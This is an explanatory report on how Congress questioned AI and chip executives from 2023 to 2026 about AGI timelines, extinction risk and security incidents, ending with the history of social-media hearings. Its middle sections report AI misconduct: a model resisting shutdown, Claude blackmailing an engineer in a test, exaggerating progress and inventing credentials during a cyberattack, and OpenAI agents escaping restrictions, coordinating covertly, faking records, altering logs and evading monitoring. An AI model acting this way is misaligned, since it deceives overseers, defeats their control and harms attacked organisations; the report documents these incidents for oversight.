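Amodei then sorted the risks by when he expected them. Bias, privacy violations and misinformation were already present or soon would be. In two to three years, people might be able to misuse AI for large-scale destruction, especially with biological weapons. In the long term, a sufficiently powerful AI might threaten "humanity as a whole". He wrote that this might sound like science fiction but that he believed it was "at least potentially real". Because long-term risks were abstract and distant, he thought the best approach might be to practice on more imminent ones.

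Amodei noted that he and the heads of other major AI companies had signed a statement calling these risks a challenge humanity should not neglect. His paraphrase was milder than the statement itself, which the Center for AI Safety published that May and which explicitly refers to extinction.

Amodei based his timeline on how quickly the resources behind AI were growing. He wrote that a system's power is roughly the number of chips that train it, multiplied by their speed and by the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, those figures imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or roughly 180 to 8,000 times over three years. Even an exact figure would not show which new abilities the growth will bring. For biology, Amodei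 also had six months of tests with outside experts, but he offered no comparable evidence for when AI might escape human control.

His spoken answers made that danger seem closer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), he told Blumenthal that the risks from truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away but "might not be a whole lot more than that". He repeated the point when Hawley asked about a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where many AI chips are made. Amodei said the United States needed to build chip factories faster because they might take five to seven years, while truly autonomous AI might be "not much longer" than two to three years away. Taken literally, that suggests about 2026 or 2027. By the end of the hearing, he was again saying "some unspecified period".

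Amodei gave his clearest timeline for autonomous AI in an answer about chip factories, and Hawley next asked about low-paid workers in Kenya. Nobody asked Amodei what he meant by "truly autonomous" or how likely such a system was to escape control.

He also wrote that because AI systems were so difficult to control, rigorous safety standards might slow development substantially, and that "this may be a necessary outcome". He left this out of his opening remarks.

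The professors said more about how people might lose control of AI and were less precise about when. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades, down from his earlier estimate of a few decades to a century. He was particularly worried about a timeline of around five years, because scientists and governments would probably need much longer to prepare.

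He wrote that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years". He explained that this might happen if someone gives an AI a goal and the AI works out that it can't achieve the goal if anyone turns it off. It would then resist when people try. Nobody has to program it to protect itself, because survival is useful for almost any goal. Developers could try to fix such problems one at a time, but some might cause irreparable harm first.

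In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) said his research over the previous decade had focused on how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. In his spoken remarks he warned about systems that pursue badly chosen objectives. Social media algorithms, for example, were meant to maximise clicks and learned to do so by manipulating users. Chatbots might be harder to control because even their makers don't know what objectives they have. They learn by imitating people and may pick up human goals. Russell said many researchers saw AGI "on the horizon", but he didn't give a date himself.

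Blumenthal told the witnesses he thought they all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio corrected him, saying it could take a few years or a couple of decades, because research is impossible to predict.

Bengio also gave the hearing's only figure for the risk of disaster. He calculated that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but he did not say how likely it was without regulation. Such a reduction would lower a 10% chance to 0.1%, or a 1% chance to 0.01%. A senator could have asked Bengio, and then Amodei, to estimate the chance without regulation.

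Amodei was most evasive about Google, which had invested in Anthropic. Hawley asked whether Google planned to build Anthropic's model, Claude, into its search engine. Amodei said this wasn't happening at the time and that he couldn't speak to what might happen later.

### Altman's reversal, May 2025

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He testified with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD; and Michael Intrator, who runs the data-centre company CoreWeave. *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) includes no swearing-in before Altman's opening statement.

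His prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), was much firmer about timelines than anything he had said in 2023. He recalled that Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, had told a 2016 Senate hearing that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. Altman said OpenAI was now "confident" of reaching it during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He also expected AI agents in 2025 that could do sophisticated software engineering and help run a business. He thought AI might lead to a wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026 and that robots could handle routine physical tasks in 2027.

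The AGI forecast has a firm deadline, but Altman conceded that AGI is a "weakly defined term". He described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. He did not say how many fields, or who would judge.

Altman supported his optimism with several trends. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount. Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that power grows in proportion to chips, speed and algorithms. A committee cannot use either formula to predict when AI will reach human level. Altman also pointed out that computers were taking less time to beat people at new tests, typically one to two years compared with 20 in the past. This suggests that progress is fast, but passing a test is easier than doing everything a person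 can do.

Altman said little about what might go wrong. He wrote that AGI would "create new risk areas", and that this was why OpenAI tested its models relentlessly. He believed the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude", which, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with a substantial chance of human extinction. He didn't mention extinction or loss of control.

At the hearing, Altman departed from his prepared statement to tell a story about growing up in St. Louis and learning to program. His spoken opening left out the statement's most important forecast, the date by which he expected AGI.

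The committee's leaders had set a very different agenda from Blumenthal's. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, opened by saying that America had to beat China. He criticised President Biden's executive order for portraying AI as dangerous, and promised a bill to remove barriers to AI adoption. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, also wanted to win the AI race, but through research funding, technical standards and well-designed export controls. Neither raised the possibility of catastrophe in an opening statement, and it does not appear in Lima-Strong's summary of the hearing's key moments. Su urged the senators to "run faster", and Smith told them that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely.

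Altman had also turned against the rules he once requested. In 2023 he wanted safety tests for models before release and an agency that could take away a company's licence. Now he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Asked about a milder proposal, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards for AI, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

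Some of this was consistent with his earlier testimony. In 2023 he had warned Welch that regulation might help China overtake the United States. But he still wanted the agency then, and treated this as a danger that a well-designed agency should avoid.

Altman's timeline makes the reversal harder to explain. He had told Hirono that licensing was meant for when AGI got close, which might take a long time. Two years later he expected AGI within four years, so by his original reasoning licensing had become more urgent. He could argue that OpenAI had learned how to release models safely, or that competition from China had become more dangerous than he expected, but his prepared statement did not mention licensing. The political incentives had changed, because Cruz had just condemned even voluntary guidance as a threat to innovation, and OpenAI was building a $500 billion infrastructure project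 that Altman had announced alongside President Trump.

### Clark before the House China committee, June 2025

The following month, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified before the House select committee on competition with China. He said powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". By powerful AI he meant something like "a country of geniuses in a data center", a major advance on the systems of the time. He gave an earlier date than Altman but made a weaker claim, since AI that "could be buildable" by 2027 might well arrive later.

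Clark also told the committee that winning the race with China was necessary but that "we have to get safety right". He mentioned an Anthropic test scenario in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. He asked for tighter export controls and more government testing of AI models.

In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that several members came to the hearing with pointed questions about losing control of AI. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and worries a great deal about extinction, was pleasantly surprised by the hearing, although most of it was about China. He quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history".

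Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, used a film clip to warn of a rogue AI army. He also said that no country should release AGI until it was known to be safe, and that he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what strategic surprises might follow once AI systems conduct their own research and development. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised superintelligence after two other questions, but ran out of time before anyone could answer.

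Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the blackmail experiment and research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers hidden behaviour. He asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Clark said no, because companies like Anthropic publish such research, and he recommended more testing. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer," Dunn replied. Publishing the research helps others study these behaviours but doesn't prevent them.

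Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether safety and speed were in conflict. Clark said so far they were not, and compared AI to the car industry, where airbags and seat belts had helped companies sell more cars. Mowshowitz largely agreed about AI at the time, but expected much harder trade-offs later. Clark's answer was more optimistic than Amodei's written testimony from 2023, which said safety standards might need to slow AI development substantially.

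Mowshowitz thought Clark said many helpful things but "constantly pulled back from the brink". He accused Anthropic of knowing the situation was worse than Congress realised and hiding this for strategic reasons. As an example, he cited Clark's answer to Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat who asked how to protect workers. Clark talked about helping people adjust to AI but did not mention that Amodei had publicly predicted AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

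Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who testified at the same hearing, was blunter, describing a race of "humanity against time" to avoid losing control of superintelligence, alongside the ordinary rivalry with China. At the end of the hearing, he warned that AI could leave people "not just unemployed, but unemployable".

Mowshowitz admits that Clark faced a dilemma, and there is a reasonable case for his caution. Unlike Beall, Clark spoke for a company that hoped to keep working with both parties. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked him how Anthropic managed potential conflicts of interest, given that some key staff had held influential roles in the Biden administration or at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work. Clark replied that the company's goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". If he had spent the hearing predicting catastrophe, members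 like Hinson might have dismissed him as an activist, and he might have lost their support for the testing and export controls he wanted. He still gave the committee a short timeline and described an alarming experiment without being asked.

But the jobs example is a fair criticism, since Amodei's prediction was already public and directly relevant to Brown's question. The broader accusation is harder to judge, because Mowshowitz doesn't identify any fact that Clark concealed. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which suggests there was more to tell Congress. But Hubinger was speaking more than a year later, and his statement doesn't show what Clark believed in June 2025.

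The AI companies' leaders and the two professors gave these forecasts at the four hearings:

| Date | Committee | Witness | Oath | Timeline given | Disaster forecast given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Altman | Yes | More capable systems "maybe not super far" away | Could go "quite wrong"; no probability |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Amodei | Yes | Truly autonomous AI perhaps not much more than 2–3 years away | Threat to humanity "at least potentially real"; no probability |
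| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Bengio | Yes | Human-level AI in a few years to two decades | Loss of control possible within a few years; no probability |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Russell | Yes | AGI "on the horizon"; no date | Warned of loss of control; no probability |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce | Altman | None in transcript | AGI by January 2029 | None in written testimony |
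| June 2025 | House China committee | Clark | Not reported | Powerful AI possible by late 2026 or early 2027 | Warned of safety risks; no probability reported |

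## What happens when Congress invites the head of an AI company?

Heads of AI companies sometimes testify willingly, as Altman did in May 2025 at a Senate hearing about winning the AI race. But when lawmakers wanted to ask about harm to children, cyberattacks, chip exports or security failures, the executives usually avoided appearing in public. Some declined, one company sent a subordinate, and others met lawmakers privately or replied in writing. Jensen Huang of Nvidia testified at length under oath in December 2026, but only after a scandal and the threat of a subpoena.

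These are the main requests since September 2025:

| Date | Who asked | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Josh Hawley, Senate subcommittee chairman | Zuckerberg at a hearing on chatbots and children | Zuckerberg declined |
| November 2025 | Three Republican chairmen, House Homeland Security | Amodei at a hearing on cybersecurity | Anthropic sent Logan Graham |
| June 2026 | Elizabeth Warren, senior Democrat on Senate Banking | Huang at a hearing on AI | Huang declined |
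| July 2026 | Ogles and Ramirez, House Homeland Security | A briefing from OpenAI | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Casar and other House Democrats | Written answers and logs from OpenAI and Anthropic | Partial answers, no logs |
| September 2026 | Hawley, as chairman of another subcommittee | Written answers and records from OpenAI | OpenAI first pointed to its published report |
| November 2026 | Three Republican chairmen of House committees | Interviews with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel | Both agreed |
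| December 2026 | Senate Banking Committee | Huang at a hearing on export controls | Huang testified under oath |

### Zuckerberg and Huang decline

Senator Hawley began investigating Meta in August 2025, after reports that its chatbots had held "romantic" and "sensual" conversations with children. When his subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism held a hearing on chatbots the next month, Zuckerberg declined to testify, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Three parents testified about the harm chatbots had done to their children.

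Later that week, Hawley asked Meta, Google, OpenAI, Snap and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, to provide their communications about chatbot policies by 17 October. Internal messages can reveal why a company adopted a policy, which its chief executive may not remember or may prefer not to say. On that question, the documents could be more useful than an hour of testimony from Zuckerberg. But Hawley's letters were requests, not subpoenas, and Zuckerberg did not have to defend Meta's policies in front of the parents.

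Huang had even less to fear from declining. On 4 June 2026, Warren (2026) invited him to a public hearing a week later to discuss export controls and Nvidia's business in China. He would have five minutes to speak before senators questioned him. Warren signed the letter alone, as ranking member, so she could not subpoena him if he declined.

Huang wrote back that he was "unable to attend", according to the news site Domino Theory. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales* reported that he offered instead to host Warren or any other committee member at Nvidia's California headquarters. A week is short notice for the head of a company that size, and he may have been busy. Warren's staff tested this by asking Nvidia for other dates when he could speak in an open setting, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President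 & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026). The committee held its hearing on 11 June without him.

He did meet senators in private. He met the Banking Committee's Republicans in December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and had dinner with Republican senators in July 2026, a month after declining the hearing. Warren complained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026) that he still couldn't find "even an hour" to answer questions in public. She also accused him of lobbying against a bipartisan bill on chip exports. He could speak directly to the party that ran the Senate, so refusing the minority's invitation did him little harm beyond some bad publicity.

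### Anthropic sends the head of its red team

The House Homeland Security Committee had much more power to compel testimony when it invited Amodei. In a letter of 26 November 2025, the committee asked him to testify on 17 December at a joint hearing of two subcommittees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). Andrew Garbarino, the full committee's chairman, signed the letter with both subcommittee chairmen. House chairs can usually issue subpoenas on their own authority, but the three men only made a request.

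They wanted to discuss a cyberattack that Anthropic had disclosed two weeks earlier. Hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had built an automated system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and aimed it at about 30 companies and government agencies. They split the attack into small technical tasks that looked routine on their own. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made the main decisions, such as when to break in and which data to take. Several of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its progress and made up some of the login credentials it reported.

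*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025), from the House Homeland Security Committee, lists Logan Graham as a witness in Amodei's place. Graham ran Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's most advanced models. Google sent Royal Hansen, a vice president for security engineering. The only chief executive on the panel was Eddy Zervigon of Quantum Xchange, a far smaller security company.

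Graham may well have been the better witness for a hearing about how an attack worked. Someone who tests models for a living can explain what Claude did unaided, where it failed and what the next model might do better. A chief executive would probably have relied on a briefing from Graham's team.

The committee lost more on questions about Anthropic's strategy. A department head can't promise that the company will delay a model, or explain how its leaders weigh safety against keeping up with competitors. He also can't say whether Amodei stands by the timeline for autonomous AI that Amodei gave the Senate in 2023. If a member had asked, Graham could truthfully have referred the question to Amodei.

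Subordinates can be more candid than their bosses. Evan Hubinger, who works under Amodei, posted a numerical estimate of extinction risk on social media, while Amodei gave none in his 2023 testimony. But Hubinger was giving a personal view. A subordinate who testifies for the company has to be more careful, and may lack both the freedom to speak personally and the authority to commit the company. A committee that has to accept a substitute could still ask the chief executive to answer the remaining questions in writing.

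### Briefings and roundtables

Lawmakers learn a lot about AI in private. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. OpenAI was releasing its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in stages. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff. Garbarino was also holding private roundtables with technology executives.

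There are good reasons to keep some of this private. If a model has found flaws that nobody has fixed yet, describing them at a public hearing would help attackers. Private demonstrations can also change members' minds. At another briefing that month, members saw how people could use AI models stripped of their safeguards to plan a school shooting or a bombing. Afterwards, August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he had seen "very scary" and said that AI needed guardrails. Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind".

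But voters can't read a briefing, and a later committee can't use one to check whether a company has changed its story. The legal protection against false statements is also weaker. A committee aide told Axios that the April briefings were "proactive engagement" with the companies, and the federal false-statements law may not cover a friendly update. Altman's July 2026 meetings with senators left even less to check.

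That April, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and business users of AI. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "in any way" that the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," though he wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously.

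Atkinson doesn't build AI, and *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), on the website of Rep. Min's office, includes no answer to Crane from a company executive. Mark Beall, who had spoken bluntly about superintelligence to the House China committee a year earlier, warned here that America might lose its competitive edge. Crane had addressed the whole panel, so the executives could leave the question to someone else. He might have learned more by asking each executive in turn.

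The main private request of the summer came from Ogles and Ramirez, who asked OpenAI for a briefing "as soon as possible" on its attack on Hugging Face, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI ever briefed them. A month later, Casar listed the sources OpenAI had referred him to and did not mention a briefing, but one could easily have taken place privately without his knowing.

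### Casar's questions to OpenAI

On 10 August, Casar called for public hearings, but he also tried to get answers without them. He and 28 colleagues sent Altman 23 numbered questions, many with several parts, and asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the Hugging Face attack. Among other things, they asked when OpenAI first learned of the attack, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and what it still didn't know. They gave Altman two weeks to respond.

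OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and did not release the logs. According to Casar's follow-up letter of 2 September, it referred him to a talk at the Black Hat security conference, a company blog post, technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, and assessments by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Casar then listed nine matters that he considered unanswered. They fall under nine of his original 23 questions:

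| Question | What Casar wanted to know | OpenAI's response, according to Casar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What happened to the data and credentials the models took | Unanswered |
| 4 | How often models had reached the internet without permission | Mentioned earlier activity in May and June, but did not describe or count it |
| 7 | Whether OpenAI would guarantee no repeat, and would pursue self-improving AI before it had safeguards | Silent |
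| 8 | When monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| 11 | How OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety policy | Unanswered |
| 12 | What instructions and scoring incentives the models had | Outside reports describe them, but nobody has released them |
| 13 | How often models had exceeded their authority in the past year, and whom OpenAI told | Unanswered |
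| 18 | Whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action | Unanswered |
| 21 | Whether OpenAI had informed law enforcement or any government agency | Named none |

OpenAI may have left other gaps, because Casar presented these only as examples. He didn't say that it had fully answered the remaining 14.

Referring Congress to a published report isn't necessarily an evasion. A two-page letter from Altman would hardly have given Congress more information than OpenAI's sources did. According to those sources, about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated through a message board they had improvised on the company's systems, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some faked records of what they had done or tried to alter logs, and none alerted a human. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the company let the tests continue.

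Casar seems to have thought highly of OpenAI's technical report. In a letter to Amodei the same day, Casar (2026) asked whether Anthropic would publish one "of comparable depth".

But when a company answers with its own reports, it chooses what to cover. OpenAI had written about one attack, but many of Casar's unanswered questions were about whether anything similar had happened before, whom the company had told and whether it had followed its own rules. METR and Redwood, which did outside assessments, had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's agents had first got past its internet restrictions on 26 May, a month before that period began.

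### Anthropic's reply and the question both companies skipped

Casar and 21 colleagues had also written to Amodei about three break-ins by Anthropic's models. In one of them, Claude had "tried and failed" to get real money, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline, also without releasing logs. Casar wrote that the company had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year.

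Anthropic did make some damaging admissions. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. It also said that its Mythos 5 model had correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if the environment was real, but had then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

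Anthropic also assured Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented all three incidents. He replied that nobody outside the company could judge this without the logs.

According to Casar, neither company answered when he asked whether it would continue to pursue AI that could recursively improve itself before it had safeguards against a repeat. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one still. Many people who expect superintelligence soon think it will arrive this way. This question was the closest the letter to OpenAI came to a request for a justification for continuing to build.

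The wording of the question about self-improvement made it easy to skip. In the OpenAI letter, it was the last sentence of question 7, and it depended on an earlier request that the company "guarantee" that nothing similar would happen again. No careful lawyer would let a company guarantee that. If Casar had asked separately whether OpenAI was trying to build a self-improving system, and when it expected to succeed, silence would have been harder to excuse.

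He gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full.

### The senators' letters

In 2023, Senator Blumenthal asked Altman about his biggest nightmare. On 9 September 2026, he sent Altman a letter with seven questions (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Researchers had found that AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had failed to notice the posts for weeks, and whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see.

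Two of Blumenthal's questions were particularly suitable for a chief executive. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which it admitted was "less monitorable" than earlier models, and he asked why it had done so weeks after its agents had evaded its safeguards. Only the company's leaders can explain that decision. He also asked whether the company or its board had rejected any recommendations from the board's safety committee.

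The next day Hawley opened his own investigation, this time as chairman of a subcommittee that oversees disaster management. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. He called it reckless that the company had kept testing after it noticed problems. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models.

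OpenAI responded to Hawley and Van Hollen much as it had to Casar. A spokesperson said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). Hawley's letter carried more weight because, unlike the other two senators, he belonged to the majority and chaired a subcommittee.

### Huang testifies after all

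By November 2026, Huang could no longer just offer senators a tour. He had not told Nvidia's board about his affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed. US intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed had bought Nvidia chips and was under investigation for smuggling them to China. The company denies smuggling them.

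On 17 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) announced that Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had "voluntarily agreed" to transcribed interviews. They agreed after Republicans threatened to subpoena Huang, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify as Congress raises concerns* (2026).

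House members interviewed Huang under oath for 11 hours on 1 December and released the transcript three days later. In its 253 pages, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). One questioner asked whether he had a memory disorder. Huang also testified that he routinely deleted his messages, which will make it harder to check what he said.

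In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the chairmen complained about Jensen Huang's "inability to recall basic facts." He was much clearer about a hypothetical case. By the chairmen's account, he said he would still sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if the law allowed it.

Huang made his most important concession in public on 3 December, before the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Tim Scott, the Republican chairman. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In March, Warren and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks had asked the Commerce Department whether Huang's earlier remarks on smuggling had misled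 the officials who granted Nvidia's export licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

Huang conceded less than the headlines suggested. He said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them to China. To prove that false, someone would have to show both what Nvidia believed about a customer and what Huang believed about Nvidia. When Warren accused him of lying about Megaspeed, he again replied that he had believed what he said.

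Having two transcripts still helps investigators. On 1 December, Huang told the House that he had learned of Nvidia's 2025 decision to stop selling to Megaspeed only after it was made, and didn't know the reason, NPR reported. Two days later he told the Senate that the decision followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports him saying that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia look at "some of the boxes". The answers may be compatible, since Nvidia's staff could have briefed him in between, but investigators can now ask about the discrepancy.

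The senators wanted to pursue the matter further after Huang's appearance. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say," and called for subpoenas for the company's board, as Mollman and Feldman reported. Scott and Warren were both open to subpoenaing the whole board, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026).

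The committee's conditional subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also came out of this hearing. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed it because Lutnick had already backed out of one commitment to testify, and nobody audibly opposed it in the voice vote. If Lutnick misses his new date, Scott can issue it without asking the committee again, which makes it much harder for Lutnick to delay.

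Teter, the subordinate, may have provided one of the most useful facts. Andy Kim told the hearing that Teter had testified the day before about having direct access to shape export rules before the Commerce Department issued them. According to Kim, Teter had also shared drafts with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. The House committees had insisted on hearing both the man in charge and Teter, who knew the details.

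### From smuggled chips to forecasts

Huang's case is the best recent evidence that Congress can get a reluctant technology executive to testify. He declined to discuss export controls with the Banking Committee in June, then discussed them with the committee under oath in December. In between, a scandal broke and the majority party decided it wanted him to testify. It's impossible to say which mattered more, but Warren's letter alone had not been enough.

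Heads of AI developers also may not be able to rely on friends in the White House. Trump publicly supported Huang, but Lotz and Pantazi describe the scandal as one of the few issues on which congressional Republicans broadly defied the president. From January, Democratic chairs will send the invitations and will have less reason to care whom Trump supports.

Getting an executive to appear is easier than getting a useful forecast. Lawmakers could confront Huang with evidence from outside Nvidia, including criminal charges the Justice Department brought in March against three men accused of smuggling. By December he would have found it very hard to deny that smuggling was happening. Nobody can confront Altman with comparable evidence about the year superintelligence will arrive.

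"I don't know" would also be more persuasive from an AI executive than it was from Huang. He sounded evasive when he said it about his own company's past, but it is often the most honest answer about the future. A committee would therefore need to ask other questions to tell whether the executive was uncertain or just unwilling to answer.

The summer's security incidents are more like the smuggling case. OpenAI has logs, its security systems raised alarms on known dates, and its employees can say who saw them. A committee could interview those employees privately, then question Altman in public about why the tests continued. While he is under oath, a member could also ask him the question OpenAI did not answer in its reply to Casar, which is whether the company will keep working towards self-improving AI before it can contain the models it already has.

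## What did hearings and subpoenas achieve with social media companies?

Congress has questioned the heads of social media companies since 2018, and the executives it wanted to hear from usually testified. They apologized and made a few useful admissions. The most damaging facts came from the companies' own documents, which became public through whistleblowers, committee subpoenas and lawsuits. Few of the bills that senators promoted at the hearings have become law.

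### Getting the chief executives to come

Mark Zuckerberg first testified to Congress on 10 and 11 April 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it. Zuckerberg accepted the committees' invitations, so they did not have to subpoena him.

Zuckerberg answered questions for about ten hours over the two days. Two committees with 44 members between them held the first hearing jointly, and each senator had five minutes, which was too short to pursue a subject in depth. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, asked how Facebook could survive when its users paid nothing. Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." House members learned a little more from him the next day, when he confirmed that Facebook collected data on people who had never opened an account and that his own data was among the data Cambridge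 Analytica obtained.

When Zuckerberg couldn't answer a question, he often promised that his staff would follow up, and some of the follow-up was more informative than the hearings. In June, Facebook sent the House committee more than 700 pages of written answers, in which it disclosed that it had given 52 hardware and software makers access to users' data.

It's hard to credit the hearings with much else. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, but it had opened its investigation before Zuckerberg testified. Congress did not pass a general privacy law afterward.

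That summer, the Senate Intelligence Committee wanted Larry Page, who ran Google's parent company Alphabet, to testify at a hearing on foreign interference in elections, but Google offered Kent Walker, its top lawyer. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, called this a "great mistake", as Bloomberg (2018) reported, and Angus King of Maine said senators deserved to "hear from the decision-makers, not the people who carry out the decisions". The committee had heard from lawyers for Facebook, Twitter and Google at an earlier hearing. It turned Walker down, and on 5 September it left an empty chair behind a Google nameplate, next to Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook and Jack Dorsey of Twitter.

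The empty chair embarrassed Google, but the committee learned nothing from it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, did testify to the House Judiciary Committee that December. He admitted that more than 100 people had once worked on a search engine for China, and said Google had no plans to launch it. When the House Homeland Security Committee faced a similar choice in 2025, it accepted Logan Graham in place of Amodei and at least got a useful account of the cyberattack.

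The threat of a subpoena worked most clearly in October 2020. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted Zuckerberg, Pichai and Dorsey to discuss Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. They did not agree to come voluntarily. The committee's Democrats initially objected to subpoenas, but supported them after Wicker added privacy to the hearing's subject. On 1 October the committee unanimously authorised all three subpoenas. Within days the executives agreed to testify, so Wicker never had to issue them.

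The threat of subpoenas got the witnesses to testify in less than a month. They appeared by video on 28 October, six days before the presidential election. The two parties wanted opposite things from them. Republicans accused the companies of censoring conservatives, and Democrats accused Republicans of bullying the companies into leaving falsehoods online. Section 230 remained unchanged.

The Senate Judiciary Committee had more trouble getting executives to attend its 31 January 2024 hearing on the sexual exploitation of children. Zuckerberg and TikTok's Shou Zi Chew agreed to come. Jason Citron of Discord, Evan Spiegel of Snap and Linda Yaccarino of X came only after the committee subpoenaed them in November 2023. It had to use US marshals to deliver the subpoenas for Discord and X. This caused delays, but all five executives testified, and the committee did not have to hold anyone in contempt.

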